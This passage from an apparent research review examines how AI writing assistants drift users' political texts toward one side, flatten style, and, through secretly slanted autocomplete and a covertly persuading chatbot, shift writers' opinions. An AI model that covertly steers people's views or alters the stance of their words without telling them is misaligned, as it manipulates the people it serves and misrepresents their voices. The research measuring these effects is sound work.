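| Softens both | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 0 |
| Strengthens both | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0 |
| Drifts toward the tenants | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.9 | +0.1 |

For each topic, the researchers used equal numbers of tweets from the two sides, up to 200 from each, so an assistant that softened both sides equally would have an average bias near zero. Google's Gemma 3 12B instead moved tweets toward "in favor" on five of the six topics and toward "against" on atheism, and all six shifts were statistically significant. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though in a few cases a model had no significant bias on a topic.

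The average bias doesn't show whether the assistant treated both sides alike. If the landlord's post moved from 0.2 to 0.4 and the tenant's stayed at 0.8, the average bias would also be +0.1, although the assistant had softened only one side. The paper's appendix helps by reporting how often an edit moved a text across the middle of the scale. The table gives these flip rates for two of the models.

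| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control (arguments) | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
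| Death penalty (arguments) | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

On most topics, the models' edits made texts from one side switch sides more often than texts from the other. Depending on the model, 17% to 61% of tweets against feminism came out in favor of it after editing, while no model turned more than about 4% of tweets in favor of feminism against it. If the models had pulled all texts toward the middle, with some random error, both sides would have switched about equally often, as they did in tweets about Trump.

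The models mostly shifted posts toward one side of an issue, although people on the other side would experience this as softening or worse. Qwen3 32B turned a tweet asking whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president" into a post praising the resilience and wisdom of such a candidate, which raised its score from 0.04 to 0.99. Edits could also make posts on the favored side more emphatic. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a wry feminist tweet that began "I guess" so that it began "I'm proud to stand up", which raised its score from 0.70 to 0.97.

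The drift doesn't follow a simple left–right pattern. Gemma moved tweets in favor of both Clinton and Trump, and it moved tweets about atheism toward religion. *CLEAR* suggests that the drift may instead come from language models' tendency to write more positively than people do, which could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. An "improved" tweet would then favor its subject, whether a candidate, a movement or a faith. This explanation fits most of Gemma's results for tweets, but not the results for the death penalty, where all nine models flipped arguments mostly from support to opposition.

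The opinions that models express may explain part of the drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions in these statements and the direction of the model's edits. Atheism was an exception, since the models wrote statements in favor of it but their edits tended to shift texts against it. A developer who tests only the opinions a chatbot gives when asked could therefore miss a slant in its editing.

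These findings depend on classifiers, which score a text by comparing it with typical texts for and against the topic. The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, so a high score can reflect a clearer text rather than a stronger opinion. For example, removing the irony from the feminist tweet made it easier to classify. But if clarity were the whole explanation, scores on both sides would move away from the middle instead of drifting in one direction.

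A more serious weakness is that the classifiers learned only from texts that took a side, so they have no category for neutral ones. Gemma rewrote a tweet claiming that Jesus "wasn't real" into a post about his undeniable impact on history, "Whether you believe in his divinity or not". The classifiers counted this as a flip to the religious side, though many readers would call it neutral. If neutral AI prose resembles one side's posts, the classifiers will count neutralization as drift toward that side. Tsirtsis and colleagues themselves could not use these classifiers in their audit of Grok, because so many of its claims about abortion posts were neutral.

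Ordinary classifier errors are less of a concern. The classifiers correctly labelled 87% of human tweets overall and 82% of those about feminism, and the researchers edited only tweets that had been labelled correctly. Random errors on the edited versions would create flips in both directions, so they can't explain a gap between 0.4% and 61%. Still, the exact rates may be too high. Gemma's highest flip rate for tweets was on feminism, where the classifiers were least accurate. Its highest rates for arguments were on abortion and gun control, the hardest argument topics to classify. Ratings by human readers would help to settle both this question and the problem of neutral posts.

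Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found another one-sided change. They trained classifiers to predict an author's political party from 710 texts in a collection labelled "Congress", then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish the texts. The accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.59 (random guessing would score 0.49), and the classifiers misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often.

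Party differs from stance, and a rewrite could remove phrases typical of Republicans while keeping every position the writer took. The classifiers were also trained only on unedited texts, so they may have misclassified the models' formal prose. In other collections, similar classifiers overestimated the ages of people whose texts had been polished.

### Less variety in style

Sourati and colleagues' study in *Nature Human Behaviour* is mainly about variety in writing. It covers more than 880,000 texts, but its best-known result comes from a much smaller test, in which three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. The variance in writing complexity fell by a statistically significant 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the request.

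Variance is the average *squared* distance from the mean, so a 50% fall in variance means that the typical distance fell by only about 29%, and a 21% fall means a drop of about 11%. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons that the paper highlights, significantly in 10 of them, but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific texts.

The rewrites stayed close to the originals in content, and 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum. This is consistent with the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that models shift essays in a common direction, because small changes can all go the same way. A rewrite with a high similarity score may still change a claim.

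Most of the 880,000 texts come from a separate analysis of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published since 2018. Variety in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. Sourati and colleagues then used a detector to estimate how much of each month's text was AI-written. This estimate helped predict later changes in variety on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test allows for delays of up to 20 months but uses only 83 months of data.

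Even if opinions stay as varied as before, a uniform style could make people's letters less influential. A councillor who receives a hundred equally polished letters about a rent freeze might suspect an organized campaign and give each one less weight.

### What a writer would notice

A person checking these edits would reject some of them. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet tagged #AbortionIsMurder as a message of encouragement tagged #ProChoice, which the tweet's author would surely not have posted. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis for this reason, and they still found drift among the edits that stayed on the writer's side. Writers are most likely to miss these smaller shifts, and many would probably remain after a writer's review, since writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's paragraph.

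Tests could also miss some softening when models refuse to edit a text. In the test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, most models refused fewer than 2% of the tweets, but OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 9%. The researchers removed these cases, which involved offensive content, so the results may be least informative about the harshest political language, where an assistant has the most to soften.

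Newer and stronger models may make fewer outright reversals. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest combined flip rate of the nine models on all six tweet topics. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the larger Llama model flipped fewer anti-feminist tweets than the smaller Llama, but the larger Qwen model flipped more than the smaller Qwen.

Tweets are also unusually easy to misread. When given a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice that ended in #climatechangehoax, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B apparently treated the alarm as sincere and returned a worried post tagged #ClimateAction. A full letter from the landlord would give a model much more evidence of his position, so reversals should be rarer than in these tests. The model might still add hedging words such as "may" or "some", and he would be less likely to notice them in a full page of text.

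## Experiments with writers and readers

Two experiments from 2026 included the writers, unlike the tests with rewritten tweets and essays. Their main findings seem to contradict each other, but both could be true. Abdulhai and colleagues let Americans use a chatbot to write an essay, and those who relied on it most wrote more neutral essays. Röttger and colleagues had British adults write political paragraphs with and without AI, and readers thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs held more extreme and more confident opinions. The British experiment is much stronger evidence about political writing.

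### Neutral essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay answering "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to a control group that had to write without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked through a chat window.

Some writers barely used the model, and 12 refused to let it generate any of their essay. The researchers counted these 12 among 28 light users, who said the model had produced less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs supported this. The remaining 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

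Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. The paper's introduction calls this "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which readers could easily misread as 70% of essays changing their stance. The text gives only the relative increase, which could mean a rise from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. If the reported significance test compared neutral essays with all others, its result fits shares of roughly 42% in the control group and 71% among heavy users. At those shares, about 19 heavy users wrote neutral essays, some eight more than the 11 expected at the control group's rate.

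The other main problem is that participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to rely on it, which a larger sample would not fix. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, found that students' gender, race and confidence in their own abilities helped predict how they used ChatGPT. Heavy users may therefore differ from other people from the start. Abdulhai and colleagues explain on their project page that they sorted the participants before running the analysis. This stops researchers from choosing the groups to suit the result, but it doesn't make the groups alike.

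The randomized comparison is between all 55 people who had access to the model and the 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, about 56% of the AI group would have written neutral essays, compared with 42% of the control group. A gap of that size could plausibly arise by chance among 100 people.

The model clearly affected how the heavy users' essays read. In an embedding analysis, their essays formed a tight cluster away from the control group's, while the light users' essays overlapped with the control group's. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied as the control group. This shows that the model wrote much of their prose, but we can't tell from it what they would have argued without the model.

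Two chat logs from light users suggest how balance can enter an essay. One participant asked, "How does money lead to happiness?" The model replied that the relationship was "complex and multifaceted" and added several caveats to its list of benefits. The participant then opened the essay by writing that money could certainly lead to happiness but was not the primary factor. Another participant asked for help making a draft clearer. The phrase "money is not needed for happiness" in the draft became "is not strictly necessary" in the final essay. But the participant had already written in the draft that the answer might depend on other things, so the model did not introduce the hesitation.

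### Can a model recognize a neutral essay?

GPT-4o, the judge in this study, comes from the same family as the model that helped write the essays. Other research suggests that model judges are fairly good at placing a text on a scale but less reliable at deciding whether it is neutral. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared a panel of three models with three human annotators on 200 answers. The panel's typical rating correlated strongly with the humans' (0.85), and was within one point of it for 95% of the answers. But the panel and the humans put an answer on the same side of neutral only 80.5% of the time.

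*Citing Less Critically* (2026), which had models rewrite the sentences in which scientists cite one another, found a similar weakness. Its judge and human annotators disagreed mostly about which citations were neutral. This mattered little for the paper's conclusions, which concerned supportive and critical citations, but the finding about happiness essays depends entirely on the neutral label. Judges can also be biased. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models strongly favored one side when judging debates on questions without a consensus.

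Random labelling errors would affect both groups, so they would be more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one. A false difference could arise if GPT-4o rated AI prose as more neutral than people would. *Citing Less Critically* checked for this kind of bias and found that its judge agreed with humans about as well on AI-written sentences as on human ones (0.51 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Having people label the 100 happiness essays would show whether GPT-4o has this bias there, and would take little work.

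The topic limits the finding more than the judge does. "It depends" is a sensible answer to a question about money and happiness, and people gave it without AI too. One essay in the control group argued that money could lead to happiness "for some people". A landlord who wants the city to repeal a rent freeze has a specific demand, and he would be much more likely than these essay writers to notice if it were missing from his letter.

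### Political paragraphs and their readers

Röttger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,939 writers in total. The main one, in June and July 2025, had 1,501 writers who matched the UK population on age, gender and race. Each wrote about three political propositions drawn from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." The writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

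Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. The writer edited this until it reflected their opinion, then chose between the two versions. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them, with about ten readers for each paragraph.

This design avoids self-selection by heavy users. Everyone received AI text, and the study randomly assigned the model and the input it worked from, then compared two paragraphs by the same person. The main results exclude the 16% of cases where writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, since they would probably not have published the AI's. Including those cases did not change the conclusions.

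| How the writer or paragraph seemed | Average change with AI, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |

The tone became milder, but readers perceived a slightly stronger stance. If the landlord's letter followed this pattern, he would seem calmer, more cheerful and more certain that the rent freeze was wrong. The AI versions also made writers seem more privileged. They raised the odds that readers would place a writer at a higher level of education about fivefold, and at a higher level of income about fourfold.

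The increase in extremity is small, about a fifth of the increase in informativeness, and part of it may come from clearer writing. Readers who can't tell which side a muddled paragraph is on will probably rate it near the middle. They would rate a clear version of the same argument as more extreme, even though its claim is no stronger. Paragraphs that seemed clearer did tend to seem more extreme (a correlation of 0.52).

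Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, for instance how confident they were. The AI versions made readers' impressions less accurate. If the models had only made the writing clearer, those impressions should have become more accurate, so the models were doing more than revealing strong opinions that people had expressed badly.

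The effects also varied widely between writers. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unconfident (the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points in rated confidence with AI, while those who already seemed very confident (the 90th percentile) gained 2.6. Some of this gap could be due to chance, because a writer who happened to get harsh readers would probably score higher the next time anyway. But chance of that kind would not reduce the overall spread of confidence ratings, which fell from a standard deviation of 24.1 to 20.5.

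The spread narrowed significantly on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The writing became more uniform without becoming softer, at least in confidence, because the hesitant writers moved toward the confident ones. A councillor reading many such letters would find fewer hesitant ones and might overestimate how certain the public felt about the rent freeze.

### Why writers accepted the changes

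Writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the result to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Laziness doesn't explain this preference well, since they had already written their own paragraph and could have chosen it. Of those who preferred the AI's paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

When Röttger and colleagues asked about specific changes, writers objected to some they had just accepted. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement, they averaged 80.8 for being okay with AI making their writing seem clearer, but only 35.0 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme. Perhaps they didn't realize the AI was making their opinions seem more extreme, or perhaps they accepted this in exchange for a clearer paragraph.

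The researchers ran a second study with 669 new writers in late 2025. Three groups saw a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. One group's message warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, another's said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and the third's said both. A control group, which saw no message, edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the messages reliably changed either figure.

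Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text, but their study supports only the narrower conclusion that general warnings don't help much. A writer can believe that AI often exaggerates opinions and still think that this paragraph is fine, because the warning doesn't identify any sentence in it as exaggerated. Each message also reached only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

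Participants may also have edited less because little was at stake. They were paid volunteers, and nobody was going to publish their paragraphs under their names, a limitation Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. The landlord would probably check his letter more carefully, because his tenants will read it and the council may act on it. The 23% editing rate is therefore probably a low estimate for important letters, though it may be realistic for a quick online comment.

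### Two attempts to preserve the writer's stance

In a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the models from making opinions seem more extreme. They gave the models only the writers' lists of reasons, because that kind of input had produced the largest effect in the main study. Without any remedy, the AI's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

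The researchers' simplest remedy was to add 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining that AI assistance makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's stance. The increase fell to 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.08).

The other remedy, called *reranking*, worked much better. The model writes ten versions, and the system picks the one whose stance seems closest to the writer's. Because the system has no paragraph by the writer to compare them with, the researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two prediction programs. One uses a list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The other predicts how extreme each of the AI's versions would seem.

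The system then gives each version a penalty and chooses the version with the lowest one. A version that seems too extreme costs 0.688 for every point of error, while one that seems too mild costs 0.448. These weights reflect the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of change. Suppose the landlord's own paragraph would have seemed 30 points from the middle, and the AI has written two versions:

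| Version | Predicted distance from the middle | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | 36 | 6 points too extreme | 4.1 |
| Mild | 22 | 8 points too mild | 3.6 |

The system would choose the mild version, although the fierce one is closer to what he would have written. A remedy meant to reduce strengthening can therefore soften some texts. In the study, reranking cut the average increase in how extreme writers seemed by 54.6%, but they still seemed 3.4 points more extreme.

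With reranking, writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without it. Reranking also cut the gains in confidence and clarity, which writers had welcomed, by about 27% each. The qualities that make a paragraph seem clear and confident apparently also make its author seem extreme, so it is hard to remove the impression of extremity and keep the clarity and confidence.

The prediction programs were also imprecise. On new paragraphs, one missed the readers' average rating by about 6 points and the other by about 9, roughly as much as the distortion they were meant to correct. Reranking can bring the average closer to what people would have written, but a particular letter may still not match its author's opinion.

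### Trust and persuasion

Seeming more confident could help a writer win readers over, and Röttger and colleagues tested this in two further studies in June 2026. In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. Each received 20 pence per round and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. They knew that the gift would triple and that the writer could then return some of it, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

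The other study measured persuasion. Its 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. For both studies, the researchers selected pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions either very little or a great deal.

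| Advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs | Pairs with little distortion | Pairs with a lot of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.58 pence | +2.49 pence |
| Persuasion | No significant advantage | +2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects come from distortion and not from AI help itself. But their measure of distortion averages changes on all 20 rating scales, including clarity and informativeness. AI changed impressions most when a person's own paragraph was weak. Many high-distortion pairs therefore probably compared a clumsy human paragraph with a polished AI one. Readers may simply have preferred the better writing, so the results don't establish that seeming more extreme makes a writer more persuasive.

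These findings complicate the idea that AI assistance weakens political arguments. The landlord's edited letter might call the rent freeze "unfair" where he had written "theft" and still persuade more readers than his own version, though of a slightly different claim. Readers in the trust study were told only that another participant had written each paragraph, so trust could fall if readers suspected that AI had helped.

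### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can isolate the cause.

| | Happiness essays | Political paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does money lead to happiness? | Agreement with a specific political proposition |
| What the model knew | Whatever the participant typed | The writer's position, reasons or full paragraph |
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o |
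| Measure | GPT-4o's label: for, against or neutral | Human ratings from 0 to 100 |
| Comparison | Heavy users with people who had no AI | Two paragraphs by the same writer |

The most convincing explanation is that the British models always received some information about the writer's position. An American participant could paste in the essay question and get the chatbot's own answer, which training tends to make balanced. A British writer's model might receive "85 out of 100 in favor", which encourages it to argue for that side. The Swedish audit by Bruinsma and colleagues supports this explanation: OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced texts until the prompt named a side, and then usually argued for it. The debaters in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* also took strong positions on questions without a consensus.

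Röttger and colleagues can't test this explanation directly, because none of their conditions hid the writer's position. A good experiment would have people write down their opinions first, then give the same model the same question with or without those opinions. If the explanation is right, the model would write firmer, less neutral texts when it sees the opinions than when it doesn't.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Röttger and colleagues wrote specific propositions with a clear stance, so they were easy to agree or disagree with. The happiness question covers everyone's life at once, so writers are likely to qualify their answers. An essay also has room for both sides, whereas the models in the British study often had to fit an argument into 100 to 150 words. The British writers had worked out their own arguments before they saw any AI text, which may have made it easier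 to notice when a paragraph didn't take their side.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, because neutral texts can become more common while the average text becomes more extreme. Suppose that 3 of 10 texts written without AI are neutral and the other 7 are 20 points from the middle, so the average distance is 14. With AI, 5 are neutral and the other 5 are 40 points from the middle. The share of neutral texts rises by two-thirds, much as it did among the heavy users, while the average distance rises to 20.

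A text can also seem both neutral and confident. An essay with the line "Money is necessary for happiness but never sufficient" takes a middle position without hesitation. GPT-4o might label it neutral, and human readers might rate its author as very confident. Only the British study measured perceived confidence, so it isn't known whether the neutral American essays seemed timid.

The choice of models explains less, although OpenAI's model was the most balanced in the Swedish audit and an experiment that used only an OpenAI model might therefore find more neutrality. In the British study, ChatGPT-4o changed readers' impressions by an average of 8.6 points on the 20 scales, about as much as Claude (8.8) and DeepSeek (8.7). GPT-4o mini is smaller and could behave differently, which could be tested by rerunning the British study with it.

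It is also possible that the American and British results don't conflict. If the heavy users were undecided people who would have written neutral essays anyway, the American study provides little evidence of how the model affected their opinions. The British results are a better guide for a landlord who gives the model a letter with a clear position, and they suggest that the model will preserve his stance and may even make it seem stronger. A neutral text is much more likely when someone types "write something about rent control" and posts the answer.

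### Older models and newer evidence

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and the British study used leading assistants as of June 2025. The companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The third British study found the increase in extremity again with new writers, but it used the same models, and more than half of its readers had taken part in the main study. It shows that the effect wasn't a fluke of one group of writers, but it doesn't show that the effect persists in current assistants.

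In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a model had improved and found the improved versions clearer and more exciting. This fits the British readers' impressions of clearer, more upbeat political paragraphs.

*Citing Less Critically* found something closer to softening when models rewrote citations. The share that a majority of human annotators considered critical of the earlier work fell from 26% to 18%, while the share considered supportive rose from 37% to 55%. Ratings from every annotator and both AI judges showed both shifts. Criticizing a colleague's work means making a contested claim, although a scientist's citation is not a political demand.

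Van Nuenen's test suggests that newer models still change style in a shared direction. GPT-5.6 Luna's low flip rate for tweets suggests that they may be better at preserving a writer's position. If so, they should less often make a letter with a clear position fully neutral, but they could still add confidence and cheerfulness, because writers like both.

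## Experiments on whether co-writing changes the writer's opinion

Experiments on six topics have found that autocomplete that argues for one side can change what people think as well as what they write. No experiment seems to have tested whether an assistant that softens people's writing also makes their own views milder. The British finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme doesn't answer this question, because readers were judging the text, not the writers' private opinions.

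### An assistant with an opinion about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first experiment to show that co-writing can change the writer's opinion. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others got autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

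Another 500 people then labelled the sentences. In the group without AI, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as that group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These two ratios come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of sentences arguing that social media is good would be about 44% with the favorable assistant, not 57%.

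In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues estimated this shift at 0.22 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. The posts had shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, so people's stated views moved less than half as far as their writing.

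Some participants accepted suggestions to finish quickly, and the fastest writers' posts shifted most. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task still shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences with no AI text, and only 11.5% of sentences were AI suggestions accepted whole.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison of group averages fair, and the two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, so just having an assistant can't explain the result. But without those earlier opinions, the study can't show whose views changed. The favorable assistant may have changed some critics' minds, or only swayed people who were undecided.

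Only 10% of the writers who probably agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who probably disagreed, found its slanted suggestions unbalanced. The writers may have been easier to sway than, for example, a landlord writing about a rent freeze that is costing them money, since the researchers chose the topic partly because most people don't have entrenched views about it.

### Five more topics and a failed warning

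Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the test to more divisive topics in a March 2026 *Science Advances* study. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments first and then wrote without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. This suggests that arguments change minds more when they are suggested during writing than when they are read beforehand. Timing could explain part of the difference,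 though, because the autocomplete group saw the arguments later and so had them fresher in mind when surveyed.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci was less clear in an interview with him, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could mean only that the average across all participants shifted with these people included. If the people who rejected every suggestion did shift, ignoring the AI's text would not protect writers from its influence.

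The other experiment had 1,097 participants and fixed the main weakness of the social media study by asking for their opinions weeks in advance. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Suggestions from GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who saw them shifted toward the AI's position, while the control group did not. Several of these topics divide Americans sharply, so the effect isn't limited to questions that few people care about.

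The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. One likely reason is that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A general warning is easy to ignore when the text seems fine, as with the pop-up messages that Röttger and colleagues tested.

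Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the biased suggestion. Mor Naaman, another researcher on the study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Both ideas are sensible, but the study didn't test them. It also measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so we don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

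### How suggestions get into the text

*Reactive Writers* examines how writers get from a suggestion to the finished text. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased autocomplete tool, and replayed each session so the writer could explain what they had been thinking. They also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so this analysis helps explain that experiment's result but doesn't independently confirm it.

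Many interviewees stopped planning their own sentences when a suggestion appeared and began to judge whether they agreed with it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. In the logs, the median writer with AI took about a quarter of their words from it but finished only about 10% sooner, apparently because reading the suggestions used up much of the time saved.

Some participants accepted suggestions without strongly agreeing with them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another said that the text had moved away from their "original neutral stance" but that they were fine with this because they could always change it back. In that case the assistant made a neutral writer less neutral, which is the reverse of softening. Other participants resisted. One deleted "overall" from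 the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that it was, and another became more negative to argue with the AI.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that it would appear in the essay by 3.97. When they counted only words that people typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65.

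Part of this link may exist because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone already writing about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. Compared with people without AI, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favorable one wrote more about friends, family and global connections. The assistants therefore influenced which subjects people discussed, though the figure of 3.97 probably overstates the effect.

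Autocomplete can have this kind of influence without suggesting anything false or extreme. If it offers the landlord three sentences about how tenants will cope and none about his repair bills, he may agree with all three and send a letter that barely mentions the roof.

### Why writing could change an opinion

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the change in attitudes. One, self-perception theory, holds that people infer what they think partly from what they have done. A landlord who reads in his own letter that the freeze "may be unfair" might conclude that he isn't certain it is theft. This should affect people without firm opinions most, because they have less other evidence of what they think.

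*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of having said something one doesn't believe. A writer can reduce it by reporting an opinion closer to the text. *Biased scanning* works through memory. A person who has just spent five minutes on the arguments for one side will recall those arguments most easily when answering a survey about their opinion. The attention effects in *Reactive Writers* fit this explanation well.

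If people who accepted no suggestions really did shift, their own words could still explain it, because a suggestion's subject often stays with a writer who rejects it. A writer who turns down a sentence about cyberbullying may then type their own sentence about cyberbullying, which can influence their opinion just as an accepted one would. *Reactive Writers* makes a related point about self-persuasion, the finding that people are more easily convinced by arguments they have worked out themselves.

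Some suggestions may also have persuaded writers in the ordinary way, by raising points that were new to them. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because few participants felt influenced and the posts leaned toward the AI's side from the first sentence, while they would expect good arguments to win people over gradually. Neither reason is very strong, since one good argument can work at once and people often misjudge what has influenced them. The weaker effect of the static list is better evidence that information alone isn't enough.

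These explanations have different implications for tools that edit a finished draft. The landlord has already chosen his arguments by the time he gives such a tool his letter, so it can't draw his attention away from them while he writes. But it can still give him milder words to send under his own name, and self-perception could then make him less sure of his view.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

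A much larger experiment on chatbots seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters use it for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot was instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used the same chatbot without this instruction.

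The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about 0 to 0.069), equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on the policy. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and open versions. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the covert argument moved by 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, with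 a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

In a side experiment, the researchers paid people on the same platform to discuss social media with either a chatbot that favored it or one that gave a balanced account. This allows a rough comparison with autocomplete on the same topic.

| What the AI did | Topic | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
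|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete for one side, one session | Social media | 0.22 (favorable) and 0.19 (critical) |
| Favorable chat, compared with balanced chat | Social media | 0.17 |
| Covert remarks over eight weeks | Universal basic income | 0.03 |
| One open argument | Universal basic income | 0.36 |

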